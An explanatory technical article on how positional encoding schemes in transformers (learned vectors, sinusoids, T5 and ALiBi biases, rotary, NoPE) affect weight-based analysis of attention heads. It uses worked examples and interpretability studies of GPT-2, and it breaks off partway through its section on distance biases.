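# Positional encoding schemes and their effect on attention circuit analysis

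## Attention scores, query-key matrices and the need for position

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all large language models, process a sequence such as a text by moving information between its elements, called tokens. They do this through attention, which compares tokens by their content. On its own, this comparison does not depend on the tokens' order, so designers add a positional encoding, a rule that makes it depend on their positions. Several such rules are in use, and they enter the computation at different points. The choice matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, because it determines which calculations on a network's weights correctly show where a token attends.

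### From tokens to attention scores

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. In the examples below, each token is a whole word. An embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for every vocabulary entry, and the model starts by looking up the column for each token in the text, which gives one vector per position. Each layer then reads these vectors and adds to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

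An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector $x_j$ at position $j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Queries and keys are short, often 64 or 128 numbers. Their dot product is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j .$$

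Position $i$ is the one that receives information and position $j$ is a possible source. The softmax turns the scores of one query into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}} .$$

The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without this rule, a model learning to predict the next token would have access to that token during training. The head then takes the weighted average of the source vectors, passes it through two further matrices that determine what information the head moves, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. The scores determine only which positions that information comes from.

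*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition, which also divides each score by the square root of the query dimension. The formulas here omit this constant because we can fold it into $W_Q$. The survey defines the whole attention mechanism without position, then adds positional encoding separately.

### One matrix in place of two

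The scores, and therefore the attention pattern, depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, the query-key matrix. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ changes the queries and keys but leaves every score the same. A single coordinate of a query has no meaning of its own in this setting, so the object to study is $W_{QK}$.

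$W_{QK}$ as it stands is a grid of numbers between unnamed residual-stream dimensions. In the first layer, though, the residual stream holds only token embeddings, so one can multiply the embedding matrix in on both sides:

$$W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_E .$$

The result has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the score for a query from token $a$ and a key from token $b$. Elhage and colleagues call this product the head's QK circuit. More generally, the QK circuit is the whole path from the model's inputs to a head's scores. For heads in later layers, this path also runs through the heads in earlier layers.

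A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a vocabulary of three words with two-dimensional embeddings: "only" is $(1, -1)$, "dogs" is $(0, 1)$ and "bark" is $(1, 0)$. Let the head have

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query for "bark" is $(1, 1)$ and the key for "dogs" is also $(1, 1)$, so their score is 2. The full table is:

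| Query token | Key "only" | Key "dogs" | Key "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "only" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "dogs" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "bark" | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In the text "only dogs bark", the last token can attend to all three tokens. The softmax of its row (−1, 2, 1) gives 3.5 percent of the attention to "only", 70.5 percent to "dogs" and 25.9 percent to "bark". One can see from the table that this head links a verb to its subject, without running the model on a sentence.

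Real tables are harder to read. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a table with some 2.5 billion entries, though its rank is at most the length of a query vector, so it contains far less independent information than its size suggests. The rows are also not on a common scale. Adding 5 to every score in the row for "bark" would not change the three percentages, because the softmax depends only on differences within a row. Elhage and colleagues point out that weights for different queries are not comparable and that no normalisation is clearly the right one.

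Normalisation layers require a further correction. Transformers rescale the residual-stream vector before each attention layer, and many recent ones also rescale every query and key. In the first layer the scaling factors depend only on the token, so one can calculate them once per vocabulary entry and correct the table. In later layers they also depend on the token's context.

### What shuffling leaves unchanged

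"Dogs only bark" and "only dogs bark" have different meanings, but reversing the first two words doesn't change the attention scores. The score from "bark" to "dogs" is still 2, and the score from "bark" to "only" is still −1, because the table has no entry for a word's position. The softmax sums the same three exponentials, so the last token gives "dogs" 70.5 percent of its attention whether "dogs" is one step back or two, and the head adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases. A one-layer transformer of this kind would make identical predictions for the next word after either phrase.

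The same property rules out some simple and useful behaviour. For example, the first layer of such a model cannot contain a previous-token head, which always attends to the token just before the current one, because no entry in the table depends on where the tokens appear in the sequence.

A causal mask makes attention depend on token order even without positional encoding. In "only dogs bark", the token "dogs" can attend to "only" and to itself, and scores of 0 and 1 respectively give "only" 27 percent of the attention. In "dogs only bark", "dogs" comes first and can attend just to itself. The pairwise scores are the same in both texts, but the mask allows different pairs, so the vector at "dogs" differs after the first layer. A second layer could use this difference. Transformers without positional encoding, usually called NoPE models, depend on the mask for information about order.

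### Reading weights and watching activations

There are two broad ways to find out what a head does. One is to run the model on texts and look at the resulting attention patterns. The other is to work out what the head does from its weight matrices alone, which is called weight-based analysis. The table of scores above comes from weight-based analysis.

Looking at attention patterns is easier and works at any depth in any architecture, but the results depend on which texts the researcher chooses. A head that attends to the previous token in a hundred paragraphs of English prose may behave differently in computer code or in an untested language. The table covers every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, so researchers want weight-based results, particularly when looking for rare behaviour that a sample of texts would probably miss.

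Elhage and colleagues used both methods on the same heads. In a two-layer model they found heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. At a second "Harry", for example, such a head attends to the "Potter" that followed the first. They named these induction heads. They displayed the patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and warned that a single text, especially a famous one, was weak evidence of how the heads behave in general. They then ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and found the same pattern.

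"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes that a previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward, and that the induction head's query-key matrix matches the current token against that copy. If so, the product of the weight matrices along this path should give high scores to matching tokens. The paper summarizes this product by its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions that it does not turn. Mostly positive eigenvalues indicate that groups of tokens tend to raise the scores of the same groups. The induction heads all lay at the extreme positive end. The paper treats this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some token with itself.

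Examining the weights can also reveal errors that nobody would think to test for. In a one-layer model, one table determines which source token a head attends to, and another determines how that token changes the prediction. The two tables share only the source token. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head which raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

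For any two given vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the bare score formula is exact at every depth, but it does not determine which vectors actually occur in layer 30. The models in that paper had at most two layers and only attention heads. Ordinary transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters and apply a nonlinear function, so one cannot multiply through them as one multiplies through $W_E$. Even an exact score does not determine the attention weight, which also depends on what else is in the text. Calculations on model weights can also contain errors. The code behind the paper's diagram of which heads feed which turned out to have a bug, and the corrected diagram showed two induction heads relying on an additional head that the first account had missed.

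*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* leaves position out of its equations because there were several competing methods and "they would complicate our equations". Yet no table of token pairs can describe the few mainly positional heads in its one-layer models, including one that attended to the current or the previous token.

### Four places where position can enter

The offset $n = i - j$ is the query position minus the key position, so $n = 1$ refers to the previous token. Designers have put position into the score at four points.

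They can add it to the token vector at the start. Each position $i$ gets a vector $p_i$, and the residual stream begins as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + p_i ,$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) gives this as the general form of an absolute scheme. The vectors $p_i$ may be fixed sinusoids, meaning sine and cosine waves of different frequencies sampled at position $i$, or the model may learn them in training. Either way every later layer can read them, and the score splits into terms for content, for position and for the two mixed.

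They can add the same sort of vector to the inputs of the query and the key only, and leave the residual stream as it was:

$$s_{ij} = (x_i + p_i)^T\, W_{QK}\, (x_j + p_j) .$$

In their models, Elhage and colleagues added sinusoidal position vectors just before the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the information that a head moves contains no position vector.

They can leave queries and keys alone and add a number to the score:

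$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j + b(n) .$$

In T5, $b(n)$ is a learned number for each offset or range of offsets. In ALiBi (attention with linear biases), it is $-mn$, with a fixed slope $m$ for each head. With $m = 1$, the attention scores in the example above depend on word order. "Dogs" receives just under half of the attention from "bark" in "only dogs bark", and 26 percent in "dogs only bark".

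Or they can rotate the query and the key. Rotary embedding, or RoPE, groups the coordinates of each into pairs and turns every pair by an angle proportional to the position:

$$s_{ij} = (R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) .$$

Here $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. It turns coordinate pair $k$ by $i\,\theta^{-2k/d}$ radians, where $k$ counts from zero, $d$ is the length of the query and $\theta$ is a constant, commonly 10,000. Rotating both vectors makes the matrix between $x_i$ and $x_j$ depend on the offset between $i$ and $j$. Implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. The Hugging Face convention, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes it, pairs coordinate $k$ with $k + d/2$, while some other code pairs neighbouring coordinates. Anyone who reads rotary weights from a file has to know which convention applies.

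There are few ways to encode position, partly for a mathematical reason. A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street asked which encodings are possible if position acts on queries and keys through linear maps, only the offset matters, and the effect varies continuously with distance. Shifting by one distance and then by another must equal shifting by their sum, and the only families of matrices with that property are exponentials of one fixed matrix. In suitable coordinates, almost all of these break up into parts that shrink with distance, parts that stay constant (which is NoPE) and parts that rotate, with or without shrinking. In the one remaining class, terms grow as polynomials of distance. ALiBi's linear penalty belongs to this class once the queries and keys have two extra coordinates.

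### Which schemes current models use

The original transformer of 2017 added sinusoidal vectors to its embeddings. In 2019, GPT-2 used learned vectors and T5 introduced its score bias. ALiBi and rotary embedding both date from 2021, and rotary then became the standard. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka names the move from absolute to rotary encoding among the few visible changes between GPT-2 and the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 models of 2024 and 2025. Elsewhere, Raschka lists Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 as typical models that use it.

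By late 2026 the picture is more mixed. Many models now alternate local layers, in which a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, with global layers that cover the whole text, and the two types of layer often treat position differently. The fact sheets that Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, compiles for open models include these cases from 2026:

| Positional scheme | Models |
|---|---|
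| Rotary throughout | IBM Granite 4.1 30B; NVIDIA's 4B looped transformer |
| Rotary on part of each head | Gemma 4 12B (global layers); Qwen3.8-27B |
| Rotary in local layers, NoPE in global layers | Meta's 816B model; Aleph Alpha's 78B model; Domyn Edge |
| NoPE in all attention layers | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro; Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Learned relative bias | Inkling; Inkling 2 Mini |

The combination of local rotary and global NoPE layers is common among the newest releases, with at least six entries dated October or November 2026. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes a shift in global layers from full rotary to partial rotary and then to none. Gemma 4 uses partial rotary in its global layers, which rotate only the first quarter of the coordinate pairs, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers*. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for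 Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) identifies these as the faster-turning pairs.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has no rotary layers. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, considers it the first frontier-level model to use NoPE everywhere. However, 69 of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention that processes tokens one after another and updates a running memory. SGLang, a project that builds software for serving models, explains that position enters implicitly through this recurrence. NoPE in such a hybrid model is therefore a different condition from NoPE in a transformer with only ordinary attention layers.

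Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, went back to adding a number to the score, as T5 and ALiBi do, but its $b(n)$ depends on the querying token as well as the offset. LMSYS (2026) calls this a query-conditioned bias. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains that a fourth projection, beside those for query, key and value, computes a feature from each token, which the model combines with the distance. Raschka reports that in global layers the bias reaches back 1,024 tokens, and more distant tokens get no explicit position term. Inkling also applies a short convolution to the keys after $W_K$, which blends each key with the three before it. Order therefore also affects the score through the keys, and a key no longer belongs to a single token.

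Researchers who want to work out attention scores from weights therefore have to check the scheme layer by layer. In Meta's 816B model, $W_{QK}$ gives the scores in the 16 global layers, apart from the rescaling of queries and keys. In the 46 local layers, the rotations come between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so their product alone gives the right score only at offset zero.

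## Position vectors added to token vectors

GPT-2, which interpretability researchers still use as a test case, stores 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each position in its context window. Its first-layer heads apply their query-key matrices to the sum of a token's embedding and its position vector, so to explain why a head attends where it does, researchers have to separate the effect of the token from the effect of its position.

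### Four terms from one matrix

Let $c_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$ (its content) and $p_i$ the position vector, so that $x_i = c_i + p_i$. Multiplying out the first layer's attention score gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = c_i^T W_{QK}\, c_j + c_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, c_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j .$$

| Term | Depends on | Something it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Content-content | Both tokens | Verbs attend to nouns |
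| Content-position | Query token, key position | Full stops attend to the start of the text |
| Position-content | Query position, key token | Tokens late in the text attend to names |
| Position-position | Both positions | Every token attends to the one before it |

The content-content term is the table of token pairs from the "only dogs bark" example. The position-position term is a table with one row and one column per position. In GPT-2 this table is 1,024 by 1,024, and a previous-token head would have high values in a stripe just below the diagonal. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) attributes all offset-dependent structure in models with learned absolute vectors to this term. The other three terms each contain at most one of the two positions, so they cannot be functions of the offset.

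One fixed matrix, $W_{QK}$, produces all four terms. If token vectors and position vectors pointed in similar directions, any change to how a head compares tokens would also change how it compares positions. If they point in different directions, $W_{QK}$ can determine the four terms almost independently, although the terms still share the matrix's limited rank, which is at most 64 in the smallest GPT-2.

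For a given query, two of the four terms in the attention score depend on the key's token and the other two on the key's position, so the score is one number for the token plus one for the position. A first-layer head can favour "dogs" and can favour the previous token, but it cannot favour "dogs" only when "dogs" is the previous token. If replacing "only" with "dogs" raises the score by 3 at one position, it does so at every position.

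### Selecting an offset by rotation

Sinusoidal vectors make it easy to build a position-position term that depends only on the offset $n = i - j$. The original transformer's position vectors, as *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) gives them, consist of pairs

$$\sin\!\left(i / 10000^{2k/d}\right), \quad \cos\!\left(i / 10000^{2k/d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $k$ numbers the pairs from zero. Each pair is a point on a circle that moves by a fixed angle per token. The fastest moves by one radian and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Going from any position to the next therefore rotates each pair by the same angle wherever in the text the step happens. Elhage and colleagues note that $W_{QK}$ can use this to select any offset, by containing the right rotation.

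Take a single pair that turns by 30 degrees ($\pi/6$ radians) per token, with the cosine written first. Position 2 has the vector $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and position 3 has $(0,\ 1)$. Let $W_{QK}$ act on these two coordinates as ten times a rotation by 30 degrees:

$$W_{QK} = 10R, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\,p_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = p_3 .$$

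The rotation turns each key's position vector into the vector of the next position. The key one step back then lines up exactly with the query, and the score is

$$p_i^T\, (10R)\, p_j = 10 \cos\big(30^\circ \times (n - 1)\big).$$

A query at position 3 gives these results:

| Offset $n$ | Key position | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8.7 | 17.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 65.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 8.7 | 17.1% |
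| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.4% |

The scores for these offsets would be the same at position 103, but the key 13 steps back would also score 10, because 12 more steps complete a full rotation. A second pair with a slower rotation breaks the tie. If it turns by 3 degrees per token and $W_{QK}$ rotates it by 3 degrees with the same factor of ten, offset 13 scores 1.9 points below offset 1 and receives about 15 percent as much attention. With many pairs, the peaks coincide only at the chosen offset. If $W_{QK}$ rotated the two pairs by 60 and 6 degrees instead, the head would attend two tokens back.

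### Keeping position out of the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues used this property in models whose sinusoids enter only the queries and keys. According to their technical notes, they kept position out of the residual stream to exclude a family of algorithms based on "pointer arithmetic", and did so without the "distorted QK matrices" of rotary embedding.

Rotary embedding also keeps position vectors out of the residual stream, but its effective matrix between two tokens' contents changes with the distance between them. With added sinusoids, one content-content table applies at every offset. Because no layer writes $p_i$ into the residual stream, a researcher can separate the position terms as exactly in the second layer as in the first.

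Pointer arithmetic treats a position vector as an address. When addresses are in the residual stream, one head can copy an address from one token to another and a later head can compute with it. Induction heads can work this way. Suppose "Harry Potter" occupies positions 2 and 3 and a second "Harry" stands at position 9. The steps are:

1. A first-layer head at position 9 attends to the earlier "Harry" and adds a copy of $p_2$ to the residual stream at position 9.
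2. A second-layer head forms its query from that copy. Its $W_{QK}$ rotates key positions backwards by one step, which turns $p_3$ into $p_2$.
3. The key at position 3 now matches best, and the head attends to "Potter".

*Induction heads*, an illustrated guide, describes both this version and the one that relies on a previous-token head. According to the guide, the pointer-arithmetic version seems to form less easily, though much of this depends on architectural details.

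Pointer arithmetic would make a model harder to analyse, because the residual stream at position 9 would contain two addresses, $p_9$ and $p_2$, and an expansion that includes only $p_9$ would attribute part of the score to the wrong cause. There is little evidence on how often trained models do this. Variengien, who co-wrote a study of how GPT-2 Small handles a name that occurs twice in a sentence, suspects that the model subtracts positions to compute a relative pointer from the second occurrence to the first, but calls the evidence for this "quite small".

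### The shape of learned position vectors

Each position vector in GPT-2 is a list of learned numbers, 768 in the smallest model, and nothing in the design requires these vectors to resemble sinusoids. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation, and the positions formed a helix along them. The position vectors also lie mostly outside the directions that the token embeddings use. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the cosine similarity between a token embedding and a position vector never exceeds 0.15. $W_{QK}$ can therefore handle content and position almost separately in GPT-2.

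A point moving along a helix goes round a circle while its third coordinate advances steadily. Moving by a fixed number of tokens is always the same rotation plus the same shift, so one matrix can express "look back by this much" for the whole text. If position vectors instead lay at equal steps along a straight line, the position-position score for any one query would rise or fall steadily with the key's position, so it would always be highest at one end of the available text and never at the previous token. Commenters on Yedidia's post suggested that the vectors may also curl because layer normalization rescales every vector to a standard length, which would destroy distances along a line.

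Yedidia looked at nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford researchers, and saw the helix clearly in all but the largest OpenAI model, gpt2-xl. The Stanford helices were less smooth and had more turns. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a helix in a much smaller network.

Models further from GPT-2 are less consistent. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) measured how similar the position vectors are at each distance. For a helix, this similarity rises and falls with distance in waves.

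| Model family | Similarity of position vectors as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Regular waves at every size |
| OPT | Waves like GPT-2's at 350M parameters; none at 125M or from 1.3B to 6.7B |
| Galactica | Waves at 125M and 1.3B; closer to a plain decline at 6.7B |
| CodeParrot | Waves at 110M, unlike those of GPT-2; a different pattern again at 1.5B |

CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code, so the training data evidently affects the pattern. Luo and Love found only a weak decline over the first 450 tokens in copies of the smallest GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles. They doubt that the waves reflect any structure in language, since the peaks fall at different distances in different models. Learned vectors tend to be more alike at short distances, but the helix is a property of GPT-2 and some of its relatives. Interpreting position terms in another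 model therefore requires examining that model's vectors first.

### A model in which the score splits cleanly

The expansion is most useful when one of its parts turns out not to matter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with one layer, one head and learned position vectors to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 copies they trained from different random starting points had an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

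Only the output at the last position counts in this task, so the query always comes from the same place. The researchers therefore treated the last position's vector $p_q$ as part of the query's content. They also moved the average of all position vectors, $\bar p$, into the content of every key. This reduces the four terms to two:

$$s_{qj} = \underbrace{(c_q + p_q)^T W_{QK}\,(c_j + \bar p)}_{\text{position-independent}} + \underbrace{(c_q + p_q)^T W_{QK}\,(p_j - \bar p)}_{\text{position-dependent}} .$$

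A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ordered by size, shows that the position-independent part has one component about 600 times larger than the next. This component is nearly constant on the query side, so the attending token makes almost no difference to the score. On the key side, it increases with the number. Raising a key by 1 adds 1.24 to its score on average, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the head attends to the largest number present.

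Entries in the position-dependent part averaged only 0.31, and setting them all to zero left the accuracy at 99.93 percent. The researchers then used the split to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that handles the position-independent tables separately and assumes the worst possible order of the numbers takes about $2^{25}$ and still guarantees 95 percent accuracy.

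The task favours this outcome because the largest of four numbers is the same in any order. The result shows that the expansion can identify an irrelevant part and support a rigorous argument. In a language model, the position terms contribute to the computation.

### Which terms matter in GPT-2

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) carries out the full expansion for the 12 heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer. GPT-2 adds a constant vector $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query. This creates two more terms that depend only on the key, one on its token and one on its position.

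They subtracted each of the six terms from the scores in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The content-content, position-position and two bias terms had large effects, while the two mixed terms, content-position and position-content, had smaller ones. Most of the first layer's behaviour therefore comes from comparing tokens with tokens and positions with positions, plus fixed preferences for certain keys. In head 7, for example, the bias-content term tends to be higher for rare tokens.

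Head 7 shows how the terms work together. GPT-2 often splits a word into several tokens, and early layers are thought to rejoin the pieces. With "iens" as the query, the content-content term ranks "sap" and "Al" highest among all 50,257 possible keys, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". That term alone would favour a "sap" hundreds of tokens back as much as an adjacent one, but the position terms add a preference for nearby tokens.

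They do it with two shapes. The bias-position term rises almost in a straight line along the text, while the position-position term goes up and down in waves. A rising line $aj$, with slope $a$, depends on the key's absolute position, but it has the same effect as a penalty on distance:

$$aj = ai - an .$$

For a given query, $ai$ is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it and only $-an$ remains. So although offset dependence in the scores comes from the position-position term alone, the attention pattern can acquire a distance penalty from another source. A helix would also produce the two shapes, the line from its axis and the waves from its circle. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, nearly all the attention fell on the nearest tokens and the waves almost disappeared.

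They compared this prediction with the model's average attention on web text, for queries at position 500. Head 7 matched it closely, but head 1 did not. Head 1's position terms predict that a token attends mainly to itself, but its content-content scores run from about −47 to 127 and override them. Position terms read from the weights predict a head's attention well only if its content terms are not much larger.

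The helix has an outlier at each end. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the last vector, for position 1,023 (counting from zero), is undertrained because GPT-2 never had to predict a token after that position. Its position-position scores are flat and close to zero. The first vector is unusually large. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that the first position's key aligns with the query bias in a way that no other position's key does. This helps make the first token an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its content.

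### Positional kernels

Since the score for a given query is a number for the key's token plus a number for its position, the softmax turns the sum into a product. Write $u_j$ for the terms that contain the key's content and $v_j$ for those that contain its position. Then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_j}\, e^{v_j}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{u_{j'}}\, e^{v_{j'}}} .$$

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, scales the position factor $e^{v_j}$ to sum to 1 over the available keys and calls the result the head's positional kernel. This is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same.

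For the query "bark", the content scores were −1 for "only", 2 for "dogs" and 1 for "bark". Suppose the head also has a kernel that halves with each step back. Then "dogs" receives 57 percent of the attention in "only dogs bark" and 39 percent in "dogs only bark". The kernel alone accounts for the change, because the content factor of "dogs" is 20 times that of "only" in both texts.

Kernels in GPT-2 Small's first layer fall into three types, which the post *positional kernels of attention heads* assigns to individual heads:

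| Kernel | First-layer heads | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Local, with a sharp decline | 3, 4, 7 | Joining adjacent tokens into words and phrases |
| Slowly declining | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Summarizing the recent text |
| Close to uniform | 5, 11 | Finding a match anywhere in the text |

A kernel can in principle differ for every query token and position, but Gibson found that its shape depends only weakly on the current token and tends to move with the query. It is therefore reasonable to describe each head as having a single kernel. This kernel provides information that the content table lacks. For example, earlier work had identified heads 1, 5 and 10 as duplicate-token heads, which attend to previous occurrences of the current token. Their kernels suggest that heads 1 and 10 mostly attend to nearby duplicates, while head 5 attends to duplicates throughout the preceding text.

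Gibson also used kernels to find neurons. Six of the slowly declining heads average over similar stretches of text and depend only weakly on content. The softmax denominator in such heads stays fairly stable across texts, because an average over many tokens varies little. Gibson measured the denominators on one calibration text and treated them as constants. The combined output of the six heads then becomes a weighted sum with one contribution per token, which can be calculated from the weights.

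Gibson looked for neurons in the first feed-forward layer that respond strongly to this sum and found more than a hundred that track the kind of text being read. One separates Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "Labour" and "£" raise its activation, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. This neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so a search for neurons that fired there would have missed it. On 1,000 web texts, the approximate and true contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 across neurons. The method is weaker on text with an unusual share of very common words, such as computer code or the Bible.

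### Where the split is only approximate

Layer normalization is the first complication. In GPT-2 it divides each vector by a number $\sigma$ that measures the spread of its entries. The position-position term, for instance, becomes

$$\frac{p_i^T\, W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j} .$$

The factor $\sigma_i$ is the same for every key, so it only sharpens or flattens query $i$'s attention pattern. The factor $\sigma_j$ depends on both the token and the position of the key. Kamoda and colleagues kept these factors in their expansion, which makes it exact, but each "position" term therefore also depends somewhat on the token.

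Two properties of GPT-2 limit the damage. Position vectors are nearly at right angles to token embeddings, and after about the first 100 positions their lengths vary only moderately. By Pythagoras, the length of the sum is then close to

$$\sqrt{|c_j|^2 + C^2}$$

for a constant $C$, the typical length of a position vector. This depends on the token alone, so one correction per vocabulary entry is still enough for the content terms.

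The position terms remain a problem, because at any fixed position the length of the sum still varies by about 20 percent in either direction from token to token. A position score of 10 could be anywhere from about 8.3 to 12.5. Gibson reduced the error by measuring each key's position vector relative to the query's own. Nearby keys, which get most of the attention in most of these heads, then have small position terms, so a 20 percent error in those terms changes the scores only slightly. With this correction, the approximate pattern typically places 5 percent of the attention on different tokens than the true pattern does. That is accurate enough for heads that average over a long stretch of text, but a head whose effect depends on choosing between two similar scores would need the exact version.

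A more serious limit is that the analysis gets harder in deeper layers. The second attention layer of GPT-2 Small receives the token embedding, the position vector, the outputs of 12 heads and the output of a feed-forward layer. With these 15 parts, the four terms become 225, and most of the parts already combine content and position. *Positional kernels of attention heads* still estimates a positional kernel in later layers by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts, but this requires running the model. The post treats the results as heuristics because later layers can develop position signals of their own, such as the number of the current sentence.

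*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) documents how position information spreads through GPT-2. A linear regression on the output of a group of early heads could predict the query's absolute position with an $R^2$ of about 0.67, compared with roughly zero after shuffling the positions. Three of these heads attend most to a special token at the start of the text. Each head copies the same vector from that token for every query, but the query's position vector affects the attention score and so changes how strongly the head copies that vector. Later layers therefore receive position as the strength of a few fixed vectors, none of which is in GPT-2's table of 1,024 position vectors.

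## Distance biases added to attention scores

In GPT-2, position enters with the token vectors, and normalization and later layers then mix it with everything else in the residual stream. T5 and ALiBi keep position out of the token vectors and add a number to each score instead:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + b(n).$$

The additive relative bias $b(n)$ depends only on the offset $n$ between two tokens. It enters the attention score after the matrix multiplication, so the same $W_{QK}$ applies to every pair of tokens at any distance.

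### A learned table and a fixed slope

T5 is a family of Google models in which an encoder processes an input text and a decoder produces the output. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gave each head 32 learned numbers, one for each range (or bucket) of offsets. With T5's settings, the formula for causal attention in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) becomes

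$$\text{bucket}(n) = \begin{cases} n & 0 \le n < 16 \\ 16 + \left\lfloor 16\, \dfrac{\log(n/16)}{\log(128/16)} \right\rfloor & 16 \le n < 128 \\ 31 & n \ge 128 . \end{cases}$$

Each offset from 0 to 15 has its own bias. Offsets 99 to 112 share one, and all offsets of 113 or more share the last. In the encoder, where tokens can attend in both directions, each direction gets 16 buckets.

All layers share the table, which has separate values for each head within a layer. The third head in the first layer therefore has the same distance biases as the third head in the last. For a stack with 12 heads per layer, the table holds all the explicit position biases in 384 numbers.

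ALiBi replaces the table with a straight line. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, set

$$b(n) = -m_h\, n, \qquad m_h = 2^{-8h/H},$$

for head $h = 1, \dots, H$. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/256. They stay the same throughout training, and most published ALiBi models use the same set in every layer. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes, but this did not work well on texts longer than the training texts, which was the purpose of the method.

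ALiBi adds its bias after dividing the attention scores by the square root of the query dimension, so one can fold that constant into $W_Q$ without rescaling the bias. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) points out that some implementations add $m j$ instead of $-mn$. The two give the same attention weights, just as the rising line in GPT-2's first layer had the same effect as a distance penalty.

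### Two factors in each attention weight

As in GPT-2's first layer, the softmax turns the sum into a product:

$$e^{s_{ij}} = e^{x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j} \times e^{b(n)} .$$

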